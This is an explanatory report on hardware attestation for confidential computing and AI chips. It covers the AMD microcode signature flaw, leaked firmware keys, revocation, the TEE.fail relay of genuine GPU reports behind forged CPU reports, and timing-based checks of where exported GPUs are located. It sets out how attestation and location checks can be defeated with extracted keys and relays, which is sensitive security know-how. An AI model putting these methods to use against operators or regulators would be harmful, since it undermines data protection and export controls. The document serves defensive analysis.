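*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers' explanation of the flaw. AMD had computed the hash with CMAC, a function designed for parties that share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can adjust a message until it produces the same result as another. Every Zen CPU needed the same key to check patches, so reading it from one chip was enough to attack them all. The key was an example from a NIST publication, and AMD had used it from Zen 1 until at least Zen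 4. Knowing the CMAC key, the researchers could make new public keys with the same hash as AMD's.

The Google team's test patches, described by Openwall (2025), made the CPU's random number instruction always return 4. A program that took k directly from this instruction would reveal its private key with its first signature. The patches also marked the number as invalid, so software that checks for this mark would discard it, but a real attacker could leave the mark out.

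According to AMD, an attacker needs administrator privileges to exploit the flaw, and could then read or alter the contents of a confidential virtual machine. Most remote attackers lack those privileges, but a cloud operator has them. An operator could use the flaw against a hospital's virtual machine even if the attached H100 were secure.

The repair was slow. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD sent a fix to computer makers on 17 December, and the two companies announced it on 3 February 2025. AMD added its Zen 5 CPUs to the affected products two months later. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix needs a BIOS upgrade from each computer's maker, so an operating system update isn't enough. Customers of confidential virtual machines can check the CPU's attestation report for the fix.

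Keys that other makers' products rely on at boot have also leaked. In 2023, criminals leaked keys from the computer maker MSI, including those that Intel CPUs in more than 100 MSI products use to check start-up firmware. Hashes of these keys are in fuses, so MSI could not replace the keys in computers already sold. The leak let an attacker sign start-up firmware for those models, but not certify a fake Intel CPU. In 2024, the security firm Binarly found that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key that its supplier had labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of that key had leaked, but the key was in rewritable memory, so makers could replace it with an update.

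### Guarding the issuing keys

Makers can keep the root key on a computer with no network connection and use it only to certify a new model. An intruder like Lapsus$ then can't reach it from the office network. A factory's provisioner key has to sign certificates all day, so it can't have the same protection.

A hardware security module stops a thief from copying the provisioner key, but an intruder who controls the computer that sends requests to the module can still use the key to certify false keys. To limit this, if a production line makes 2,000 GPUs a day, the maker can set the module to sign no more than 2,000 certificates a day, and staff can compare each day's certificates with the chips that passed testing.

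Split control requires several people to cooperate before anyone can use a key. One way to share the number 37 among three people is to draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 37 and give each person one point on it, such as (1, 42), (2, 47) and (3, 52). Any two of them can draw the line and find 37. One person alone can't find the number, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers, and do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime.

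NVIDIA could also publish every device certificate in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and verifiers could reject any certificate missing from it. A thief would then have to publish the fake certificate, where NVIDIA could spot it. Web browsers already require something similar for websites. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple uses a public log for the software on its private AI servers, and its users' devices won't connect to a server whose measurements don't match the log. A GPU log would reveal roughly how many chips NVIDIA makes, which the company might not want. NVIDIA also couldn't use the log to detect a copied key, because the copy uses the genuine GPU's certificate.

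Requiring a second, independent signer gives stronger protection. A treaty inspectorate could certify each GPU's public key during a visit, and its verifier could accept only keys signed by both NVIDIA and the inspectorate. Someone with NVIDIA's root key could still forge certificates for GPUs that don't exist, but the verifier would reject them because they would lack the inspectorate's signature. NVIDIA allows something close to this on its ConnectX-9 network card, where customers can install their own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's.

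The signers have to be independent for this to work. CNSS's *National Security Systems (NSS) Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) X.509 Certificate Policy* describes a US government system in which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the root and other agencies can run issuers beneath it. The NSA can still create another issuer, so dividing the work this way gives the other agencies no protection against the NSA.

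### When a government gives the orders

A government might force a maker to misuse its keys. China raised a related suspicion in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors.

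The regulator's public statement gave little detail, and the accusation remains unproven. American researchers had discussed such features. O'Gara and colleagues describe future chips that could report their location or stop working without a licence, but this is not evidence that the H20 had either feature. NVIDIA's denial is also hard for China to check, because the design is closed.

Attestation would give a government a quieter option than a remote shutdown. It could secretly order NVIDIA to certify keys for GPUs that don't exist. As with copies of factory keys, China couldn't detect this by inspecting real chips. Split control offers little protection against such an order if all the keyholders live under the same government. A second signer in another country would help much more.

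A government could also have the maker, or an insider at the factory, alter the design. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, note that hidden circuits in AI chips could extract information or insert backdoors. The change needed to compromise attestation could be very small. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues designed an alteration to a random number generator of the kind Intel uses. It changed only the chemical treatment of some transistors. The generator's 128-bit numbers still passed the usual statistical tests, but an attacker who knew about the change had only about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. If a GPU used such a generator to choose k, anyone who knew about the change could recover the private key from a signature without others noticing.

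Inspectors who compare a sample of chips with the published design would therefore need to examine the transistors as well as the wiring. Researchers later found that electron and ion microscopes can show such changes, but searching a whole GPU for them would take a lot of work. Putting attestation in a small, separate block makes the search easier, provided the rest of the chip can't access the keys.

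### How a verifier learns about a stolen key

When a GPU's key leaks, NVIDIA decides whether to revoke the key's certificate. NVIDIA's certificate site has a page for reporting compromised keys. Customers can't revoke a certificate for everyone else, but they can keep their own list of GPUs to reject. A regulator should keep one too, since NVIDIA might hesitate to revoke the certificates of a large customer's GPUs.

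To mark a single GPU as untrusted, NVIDIA has to revoke that GPU's device identity certificate. The GPU makes its own attestation certificate at boot, so revoking that certificate would not stop someone who stole the identity key from making another.

NVIDIA's server answers each request for a certificate's status with "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In NVIDIA's sample exchange, the answer is valid for 24 hours. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes software that can save answers, but for no longer than their stated validity. If a verifier saved a "good" answer at 9:00 and NVIDIA revoked the certificate at 9:05, the verifier might accept a forged report until 9:00 the next day. A customer handling sensitive data can ask for a fresh answer for each check.

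Checking revocation is difficult on a network with no outside connection. A user on the NVIDIA Developer Forums reported that an H200 failed attestation at such a site because the status request timed out. Ignoring the timeout would let an attacker defeat revocation by blocking the connection. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a local system that stores revocation answers and reference files. Someone still has to bring in new answers, and the site has to decide how old an answer it will accept.

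The IETF notes that some devices have factory identity certificates that never expire and are never revoked. Their expiry date is the last second of the year 9999. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, covers issuing identity certificates to devices but leaves revocation out of scope. A buyer of accelerators from a maker other than NVIDIA should ask whether that maker runs a revocation service.

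Makers can also be slow to withdraw trust. According to Unmitigated Risk, researchers found in 2022 that Intel's attestation system still marked vulnerable machines as trusted months after the flaws became public. Revoking quickly protects customers who check reports, but it makes honest machines fail attestation before their owners have had time to install a fix.

### One identity in two places

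Revocation works only after someone notices the theft. A copied key makes the same signatures as the original, and the GPU keeps working if the attacker did no damage. If nobody notices, the certificate stays "good" for as long as the maker supports it.

The best sign that a GPU's identity has been copied is a combination of reports that a single chip couldn't have produced. Two sites might get answers from what appears to be the same GPU within a second of each other, or its reports might alternate between two firmware versions without a restart. Only someone who sees both sets of reports can notice the conflict. NVIDIA's remote service may be able to, but two hospitals that run their own verifiers would each see only what looks like a normal GPU. They could compare device identifiers, but that would reveal which machines they use.

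A verifier can make copies easier to spot by giving the GPU a new random value at each check and asking for it at the next. Suppose the GPU receives 8f2 on Monday. An attacker who has copied all its secrets presents 8f2 on Tuesday and receives 31c. When the real GPU presents 8f2 on Wednesday, the verifier knows that two devices share the identity, although it can't tell which is genuine. The GPU's firmware would need to support storing the value in protected memory and signing it.

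These methods work against an attacker who impersonates a GPU that somebody else is still using. They do little against a smuggler, who owns the real GPU and can make sure that only the copy ever answers, so the regulator still sees just one device. The regulator might notice that the copy answers faster than a GPU could or never restarts for repairs, but a careful smuggler could imitate a real GPU's response times and restarts.

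### Signatures that a quantum computer could forge

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from an elliptic-curve or RSA public key, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has publicly shown a machine that large, but estimates of the size needed have fallen. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million.

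NVIDIA's root certificate contains the root's public key, so the attacker wouldn't need a GPU or even a signature from one. Calculating the root's private key from that public key just once would let the attacker certify fake GPUs of every model.

Reports that a verifier has already checked are not at risk, since forging a signature in 2036 doesn't change what a hospital accepted in 2026. But an operator could record a hospital's encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if the session keys came from an elliptic-curve exchange.

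Chip makers have to act early because boot code is permanent. A GPU whose design is finished in 2027 might go on sale in 2028 and still be running in 2036. If its boot ROM can check only RSA signatures, no update can add support for another kind. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed disallowing RSA and ECDSA after 2035, four years before the ConnectX-7 signer's certificate expires.

A fused secret can remain usable after the signature scheme is replaced if it is only a random number. Caliptra derives keys from its secret using hashes large enough that quantum computers are not expected to break them, so one secret can produce both an elliptic-curve key and a key for a newer scheme. NVIDIA fuses an elliptic-curve private key into the H100, and moving that GPU's identity to another scheme would need support that the company hasn't described.

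ML-DSA and LMS are two of the replacements. Both take more space:

| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-384 | 96 | 96 |
| RSA, 3,072-bit | 384 | 384 |
| LMS, as used in Caliptra | 48 | 1,620 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

Using ML-DSA-87 would increase the total size of the keys and signatures in a five-certificate chain from 960 bytes to about 36,000. A data-centre network can easily carry that much data, but it would take up a lot of a small security processor's memory.

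LMS relies only on hashes, which cryptographers understand well. Each LMS key is a set of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Caliptra's version allows 32,768 signatures per key. This is enough for a maker that signs a few firmware releases a year, as long as it never reuses a one-time key by restoring the signing machine from an old backup. A GPU answering one challenge a minute would run out of signatures in 23 days. ML-DSA has no such limit, so it is the better choice for attestation.

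Support for post-quantum signatures is further along in the open designs. Caliptra's first version could check LMS signatures on firmware, and version 2 added ML-DSA for firmware and for the chip's identity. OpenTitan can check firmware signed with SLH-DSA, another hash-based scheme, whose smallest standard signatures are 7,856 bytes. Version 1.4 of SPDM, published in 2025, lets devices answer challenges with ML-DSA. NVIDIA's H100 certificates and the signed reports from GB200 switch trays use P-384, and the FSP in Hopper and Blackwell receives an RSA key with its firmware. A buyer of Vera Rubin GPUs should ask NVIDIA which schemes the boot ROM can check and which the GPU can sign with.

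During the changeover, a GPU can sign each report with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, so an attacker has to break both. Verifiers need the new root certificate before a quantum computer can forge the message that delivers it. Once such a computer exists, verifiers will also have to reject every report signed with ECDSA alone, including those from genuine H100s.

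## Genuine reports that vouch for the wrong machine

A GPU's report can pass every check described so far and still mislead the hospital. A valid signature over the hospital's challenge shows that some genuine GPU with approved firmware answered it, but not that this GPU is attached to the hospital's virtual machine. In a relay, the operator forwards the challenge to a genuine H100 elsewhere and returns that chip's answer, while an unprotected machine processes the patient records.

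### The missing link

The hospital depends on three connections, and signed reports cover only two of them:

| Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hospital to virtual machine | The CPU's report, which contains the hospital's challenge and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection |
| Virtual machine to GPU | No signature; the hospital relies on the software in the virtual machine |
| GPU to its firmware | The GPU's report, which contains the measurements |

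The GPU's report contains nothing that identifies the server it is installed in. Choosing a special challenge, such as a hash of the CPU's report, wouldn't help, because a GPU in another building would sign that too.

If the CPU's report is true, the middle connection is fairly safe. The driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the driver and an H100 derive from the session's shared secret. If the operator forwards all the traffic to an H100 in another building, the session ends in that H100, which does the work, and the operator sees mostly encrypted data. The driver only has to check that the same GPU signed the report and authenticated itself for the session.

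This protection disappears if the CPU's report is false, so an attacker can defeat the GPU's attestation by forging the CPU's. The operator's own program can pose as the confidential virtual machine, decrypt the records, process them on any GPU and fetch a report from an H100 elsewhere. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential computing can't operate without a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential machines, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" of such a system.

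### How TEE.fail borrowed a GPU's report

Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this in *TEE.fail* (2025). They built an interposer that records the traffic between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. They assembled the setup from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

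The CPU encrypts everything it writes to this memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers could recognise repeated values without decrypting them, which was enough to recover secret keys.

One of these was Intel's provisioning certification key. Each CPU has its own, and uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports for confidential virtual machines. The researchers took provisioning keys from machines that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. They could then sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection at all. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes one forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. According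 to the review, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

The researchers next tested dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running applications in Intel's confidential virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications, a programming notebook and a language model chat program, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected.

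Chuang and colleagues used a genuine GPU signature and did not extract a key from any GPU. The CPU's claim about the machine presenting that signature was false. The H100's memory sits inside its package, so an attacker couldn't simply plug the same kind of interposer into it. Revoking the GPU's certificate would disable a sound GPU without fixing the problem, because the attacker could use another one.

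On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, even though that software used constant-time code. A hospital's virtual machine also holds private keys in memory, including the one for its encrypted connection. An operator who extracted that key could impersonate the virtual machine even if every attestation report were true.

### Why the vendors won't fix it

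Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on 28 October, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel had already called this kind of physical attack out of scope after two similar attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory, and the notice keeps to that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, also places the attack out of scope and says the company plans no mitigations.

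A software update could not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the encryption engine in current CPUs through microcode. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server design supports 1 TB. The researchers say more research is needed to combine the larger capacity with the stronger encryption.

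Intel and AMD assume that the operator keeps attackers away from the server. The researchers object that many customers use confidential computing because they don't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report, so the operator may well be the attacker.

The vendors' assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, but poor for one that rents from a small provider that nobody inspects. At the large company, an intruder would have to get past guards and attach equipment to a particular server, and the company would risk its reputation if it attached the equipment itself.

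It also fits badly with NVIDIA's threat model. That model covers interposers, but the GPU depends on a CPU whose maker excludes them from its own. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's white paper could easily expect more protection than the whole server provides.

### Which remedies stop a relay

The proposed remedies deal with different attackers. The table assumes that the customer uses each one alone.

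| Remedy | Operator swaps in another GPU's report, but has no CPU key | Attacker has a key from their own server | Attacker has a key from an approved server |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU report tied to the CPU report | Stops it | Fails | Fails |
| Link authenticated by the CPU and GPU | Stops it | Fails | Fails |
| Allow-list of CPUs | Fails | Stops it | Fails until someone removes the CPU from the list |
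| Ownership statement signed by the data centre | Fails | Stops it | Fails until the statement expires or the provider withdraws it |

A customer therefore needs at least one remedy from the first two rows and one from the last two. Even together, these remedies don't stop an attacker who has secretly extracted a key from an approved server.

### Tying the two reports together

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a way to put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's. Software in the virtual machine collects a signed NVIDIA report covering all the attached GPUs and places it, with some details about the server, in a field of the CPU's report that software can fill in. The CPU signs its whole report, so an operator who later swaps the GPU report invalidates the CPU's signature. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues,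 2025), this field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it would have to contain a hash of the GPU's report.

An attacker with an extracted CPU key can sign a CPU report containing any hash. The attacker can get a fresh report from a genuine GPU, put that report's hash in a forged CPU report, and send the hospital both reports, which will match.

The design also requires all later attestation requests to come from the same IP address. This makes it harder to copy the machine's encrypted disk and start it elsewhere, but it is weak protection against a relay, because the computer at that address can forward messages to another computer.

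Tying the report to the encrypted session wouldn't prevent this attack either. A future GPU could sign a fingerprint of its session with the virtual machine, and the hospital could check that the report and the session belong together. But the attacker's program could open a real session with the distant GPU and present that session's fingerprint. Asad and Grunseid say that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. This protects an honest virtual machine, but does not help if the attacker controls the software that checks the GPU.

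NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of a reference design for confidential systems, says that a mismatch in the CPU's or GPU's evidence should lead to a denial. Its operating instructions also cover emergency shutdown of key release, which stops the system from handing out the keys to customers' data. The mismatch check helps catch faults and careless forgeries. The emergency shutdown is more useful against a stolen CPU key, but only once someone has discovered the theft.

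### Links that the hardware authenticates

At present, the GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. The driver encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU and the virtual machine can both access. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. This takes time, and the software may leave something unprotected by mistake. Gu and colleagues found several control fields in these buffers that the operator could read or alter.

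In a newer approach called Trusted I/O, the hardware does more of this work. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both rely on three protocols: SPDM, which authenticates the GPU; IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), which encrypts traffic over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and GPU; and TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), which controls when a device may join or leave a virtual machine.

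1. The server's software asks the GPU to identify itself.
2. A trusted component on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
3. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the two ends communicate over an encrypted link.
4. The GPU can now read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. In Intel's version, a mark on each message identifies trusted traffic, and the IOMMU limits the GPU to the memory of the virtual machine it belongs to.

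The CPU's hardware then enforces the connection between the virtual machine and its GPU, so an operator can't quietly substitute another GPU. IDE encrypts the PCIe link, so a recorder there would capture only encrypted data. But TEE.fail recorded traffic between the CPU and its memory, which IDE doesn't cover. An attacker with an extracted CPU key could also sign a false report that a virtual machine has a trusted GPU attached.

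Customers can't yet rely on this arrangement with NVIDIA's GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for NVIDIA's version 590 driver show that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for device authentication and PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers planned more for later versions.

### Lists of known machines

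An allow-list works against a stolen key because the key belongs to one particular CPU. Intel's certificate for the key contains a platform identifier, so the hospital's verifier can reject every CPU that isn't on its list. A thief who extracts a key from a server at home therefore can't use it to impersonate a server in a cloud company's building. Chuang and colleagues recommend allow-listing CPUs that customers know are in secure places.

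A list of CPUs doesn't identify the GPUs attached to them. The provider could record the device identifiers of the GPUs in each server, and the verifier could check the GPU report against that record. An operator relaying a challenge would then need an answer from a GPU recorded for that server. The provider would have to update the record whenever it replaced a GPU.

Several users of confidential computing have moved towards allow-lists since the disclosure. The Ritual engineer's review found that every network that published a response already had controls beyond attestation or added them. For example, Secret Network lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, but other machines must be on a list or be approved by a network vote.

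Phala (2025) responded on the day of the disclosure. It said that its servers were in professionally managed data centres with biometric entry, video surveillance and tamper-evident controls, and that anyone could check that workloads ran only on listed CPUs in verified buildings. It told customers that they remained "fully protected" and that the attack had no feasible path to its systems. These assurances are too strong, because although the measures would make an attack much harder for an outsider, an insider with access to a server might need only 15 minutes.

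### Proving that a server is in a data centre

Customers would find it hard to list every secure server themselves, but data-centre companies know which machines they own and could sign statements about them. On its own, a CPU's report doesn't show where the machine is. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines and start it on their own server. The resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre.

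Intel has proposed a format for these statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Each statement ties one platform to a named owner, according to the draft specification of 23 July, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). The verifier can check the owner without trusting the attestation service or the platform's claims about itself.

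When the provider installs a server, the server creates an identifier, and the provider signs a statement that the identifier is in its inventory. The CPU then includes the identifier in its attestation reports, and the verifier compares it with the provider's statement. If the provider suspects a theft, it can reset the server, which creates a new identifier and makes the old statement useless.

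Intel has begun to release software for this. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's community forum, announces a tool whose first version extracts the identifiers from certificates and reports. The Ritual engineer knew of no equivalent for AMD's confidential virtual machines.

Rezabek and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Data Center Execution Assurance. It combines the CPU's report with one from a TPM certified by the cloud company. An attacker might run the virtual machine at home and forward only the TPM requests to a machine in the cloud, which the researchers call a "mix-and-match" attack. They offer two defences:

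- Where the cloud company manages the server's software, the verifier compares the boot measurements in the two reports. They should agree if both come from the same virtual machine.
- Where the customer rents a whole server, the TPM also makes a signing key usable only if the expected host software has started. The virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its CPU report, which ties the two together.

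The researchers built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved that the design resists relays. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the CPU's hardware signature, but TEE.fail makes such forgery possible. The verifier should therefore also check that the CPU's own identifier is in the provider's inventory.

In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) conclude that neither approach is enough alone. Intel's is simpler but doesn't examine the software that runs the virtual machines. That software can be dangerous even in a secure building. The Ritual engineer describes an attack called BadAML, in which configuration tables supplied by the server make the virtual machine's own operating system read or change its private memory. If the CPU doesn't measure those tables, the attestation report looks normal.

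The large cloud companies differ in what they sign, according to the Ritual engineer:

| Provider | Evidence of the provider's custody | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | None in the reports for ordinary confidential virtual machines | A report could come from a machine outside Google's buildings |
| Microsoft Azure | A Microsoft certificate for the virtual TPM | The CPU's launch measurement covers Microsoft's software, not the customer's |
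| Amazon Nitro | Amazon signs the whole report | No encryption of memory, so no protection from an insider with physical access |

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Google signs certificates for its virtual TPMs, but those signatures aren't tied to the CPU's report. The Ritual engineer had heard that Google was working on linking the two. Google also offers a more restricted service that runs customers' containers, a standard form of packaged software, and signs the result itself.

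Some companies have formed a group called Proof of Cloud, with a goal similar to that of the research paper of the same name. The group plans three levels of checking, but the review found only the first in operation. At that level, people confirm in person that a provider controls a particular server. This could catch a false inventory, but checking every CPU by hand won't work for a large cloud.

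All these methods rely on the provider's records. If a dishonest provider moves an approved server to an unprotected building, the server can keep passing until the provider's statement expires or somebody corrects the inventory. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider this the main remaining gap. A short expiry period would reduce it, since a server stolen from an honest provider would pass for at most a day with a one-day statement. However, a dishonest provider could renew the statement.

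None of the proposals alone establishes where a GPU is. They protect the hospital by making the CPU's report trustworthy, so that the software in the virtual machine can check the GPU. An export regulator needs evidence from the GPU itself, such as an answer that arrives within a set time limit.

### The weaker of two attestations

An attack can also start from the GPU. If the CPU is uncompromised but the operator has extracted an H100's identity key, the virtual machine's driver will open an encrypted session with a fake GPU and send it the patient records.

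The attacker can therefore choose whichever chip is easier to break. Extracting a GPU's key might require a laboratory and millions of dollars, while TEE.fail extracted a CPU's key with less than $1,000 of equipment. Better protection for the GPU's key would do little for the hospital if its server still had a CPU vulnerable to that attack.

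## Using the key to check where a GPU is

A regulator can check where a GPU is by timing how long it takes to sign and return a challenge. No signal travels faster than light, so a GPU that answers quickly must be close to the server that sent the challenge. Researchers call this ping-based or delay-based location verification, after the ping, a short message used to measure network delay. Timing also exposes a simple relay, because forwarding the challenge to a GPU in another country delays the answer.

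### How a delay limits the distance

1. The regulator, or a company working for it, sets up a server called a landmark at a known place near the approved data centre.
2. The landmark sends the GPU a fresh challenge and starts a clock.
3. The GPU signs the challenge and returns the answer.
4. The landmark stops the clock, then checks the signature and certificates.

Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, or 200 km per millisecond. The challenge has to travel out and the answer has to travel back, so a round trip of 1 ms means that at most about 100 km of fibre separates the GPU from the landmark. In general:

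d ≤ v(T − t)/2

- d is the length of fibre between the landmark and the GPU.
- v is the speed of the signal, 200 km per millisecond.
- T is the total time on the landmark's clock.
- t is the shortest time in which the GPU could have produced its signature.

If a GPU takes between 20 and 25 ms to sign, the landmark can safely subtract only 20 ms, because the GPU may have signed quickly and been farther away. The other 5 ms might all be travel time, so the distance limit increases by 500 km. The table shows an illustrative total.

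| Part of the delay | Time | Distance added to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to a landmark 50 km away and back | 0.5 ms | 50 km |
| Routers, congestion and indirect cables | 2 ms | 200 km |
| Uncertain signing time | 5 ms | 500 km |
| Total | 7.5 ms | 750 km |

Whether 750 km is good enough depends on the site. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a GPU that passed this check there couldn't be in a Chinese data centre. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a GPU that passed the same check there could still be in one of several southern Chinese provinces.

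An owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive early, so a fast answer is good evidence that the GPU is nearby. A slow one might mean only that the network was busy, so the landmark can send many challenges and keep the fastest answer. Even a GPU limited to one signature a minute, as a defence against side-channel attacks, could answer 100 challenges in under two hours.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could keep a GPU farther away than the fibre limit allows. A cautious regulator should use the higher speed, which raises the limit from 750 km to 1,125 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also warns about dark fibre, cable that a customer leases for private use. Dark fibre avoids congestion and detours, so a smuggler could use it to fool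 a regulator who estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one whose limit already assumes that light travelled the whole way without stopping.

IAPS compared this method with two others. GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and an attacker can fake them with equipment costing about $200. Locating a device by nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi is accurate to about 50 to 500 metres in cities, but attackers can manipulate that too. Timing is accurate only to about 10 to 1,000 km, but it is still the best of the three for export enforcement because the regulator mainly needs to know which country the chip is in.

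A different protocol could remove most of the uncertain signing time. In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed keeping the signature out of the timed exchange. Adapted to a GPU, a simplified version would work like this:

1. The GPU picks a secret random number, such as 1011, and sends the landmark its hash.
2. The landmark sends the challenge 0110 and starts the clock.
3. The GPU combines the two numbers with XOR and immediately returns 1101.
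4. The landmark stops the clock. The GPU then reveals 1011 and signs a record of the whole exchange.

XOR takes far less than a microsecond, so nearly all of the measured time is travel and network delay. The numbers used in practice would be much longer, to stop anyone guessing them. The GPU's firmware would also have to keep the secret number inside the chip until step 4. Otherwise, the owner could pass it to a computer near the landmark, which would answer in place of the distant GPU.

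### How a copied key defeats the check

A timed signature shows that the private key is near the landmark. The signature is evidence of the GPU's location only if the key has never left the GPU.

Suppose the smuggler with 2,400 GPUs in Malaysia ships them to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and leaves behind a computer that forwards each challenge to the right GPU. Forwarding over fibre adds at least 25 ms, which the regulator should notice. But if the smuggler has extracted the keys, the computer in Malaysia can sign the challenges itself, so valid answers arrive on time from the approved site. One ordinary computer could do this for all 2,400 GPUs, since checking each one daily would require only one signature every 36 seconds.

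The smuggler may not need the device identity keys. If a firmware flaw leaks the attestation keys, the computer in Malaysia can use those until the regulator stops accepting that firmware version.

The check still makes smuggling harder for an owner who could defeat it. A smuggler who could otherwise show inspectors the chips and then move them has to extract thousands of keys without ruining the GPUs. This could cost more than $10,000 per chip if a laboratory has to open each one.

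### Recognising a GPU without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint instead of a key. A program takes the fingerprint by measuring small manufacturing differences in the GPU. A smuggler can copy a key onto another computer, but not these differences.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the value it finds, which shows when it got there. Some units tend to get there first because of tiny differences in the chip. The regulator supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each waits before racing. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't record one answer and send it again.

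Suppose a GPU has four units and the regulator has two fingerprints on file for a seed: 2, 1, 4, 3 for GPU A and 4, 3, 1, 2 for GPU B. A new run gives 2, 1, 3, 4. Adding up the differences gives a distance of 2 from A's fingerprint and 8 from B's, so the new run probably came from A.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s that they rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they stored eight runs as references and tried to match the other two against them. Matching a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from a pair of runs identified it every time.

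For the method to work as a location check, the regulator would have to know the fastest possible run time to within a few milliseconds, and no one has shown what that time is for a proprietary chip. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who ran the program 1% faster would save 29 ms. In that time a signal can travel through 2,900 km of fibre and back, so the saving would hide a move from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might optimise the program or overclock the GPU (run it above its normal speed).

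Combining fingerprints with signed pings doesn't fully solve this problem. A decoy in Malaysia could answer the pings with a copied key while the real GPU in Shenzhen computed the fingerprint and sent it back. The fingerprint would still prove that the owner has access to the GPU, but not where it is.

The test was also small, so even for paired runs, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%. If single runs failed to match 1.2% of the time across a company's 20,000 GPUs, the regulator would get 240 false alarms in each round. Tee and Happel also haven't established whether fingerprints remain stable as a GPU ages, changes temperature or moves to another site.

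The regulator has to record fingerprints before the GPUs go on sale. Weekly checks over five years would need 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, registering each GPU would take about 1.7 hours. Unlike public keys, the records would have to stay secret, because a thief who obtained a seed's expected answer could send it from any computer.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could still fail the next check. That might deter a smuggler who has to pass a check every week for years.

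An earlier system called SAGE also checks GPUs without a built-in key. Andrei Ivanov, Benjamin Rothenberger and colleagues presented it in 2023 and tested it on NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor to the H100. A program on the GPU computes a checksum over its own code and data, using a fresh challenge. The researchers designed the program to run as fast as the hardware allows, so adding instructions to hide altered code should make it measurably slower.

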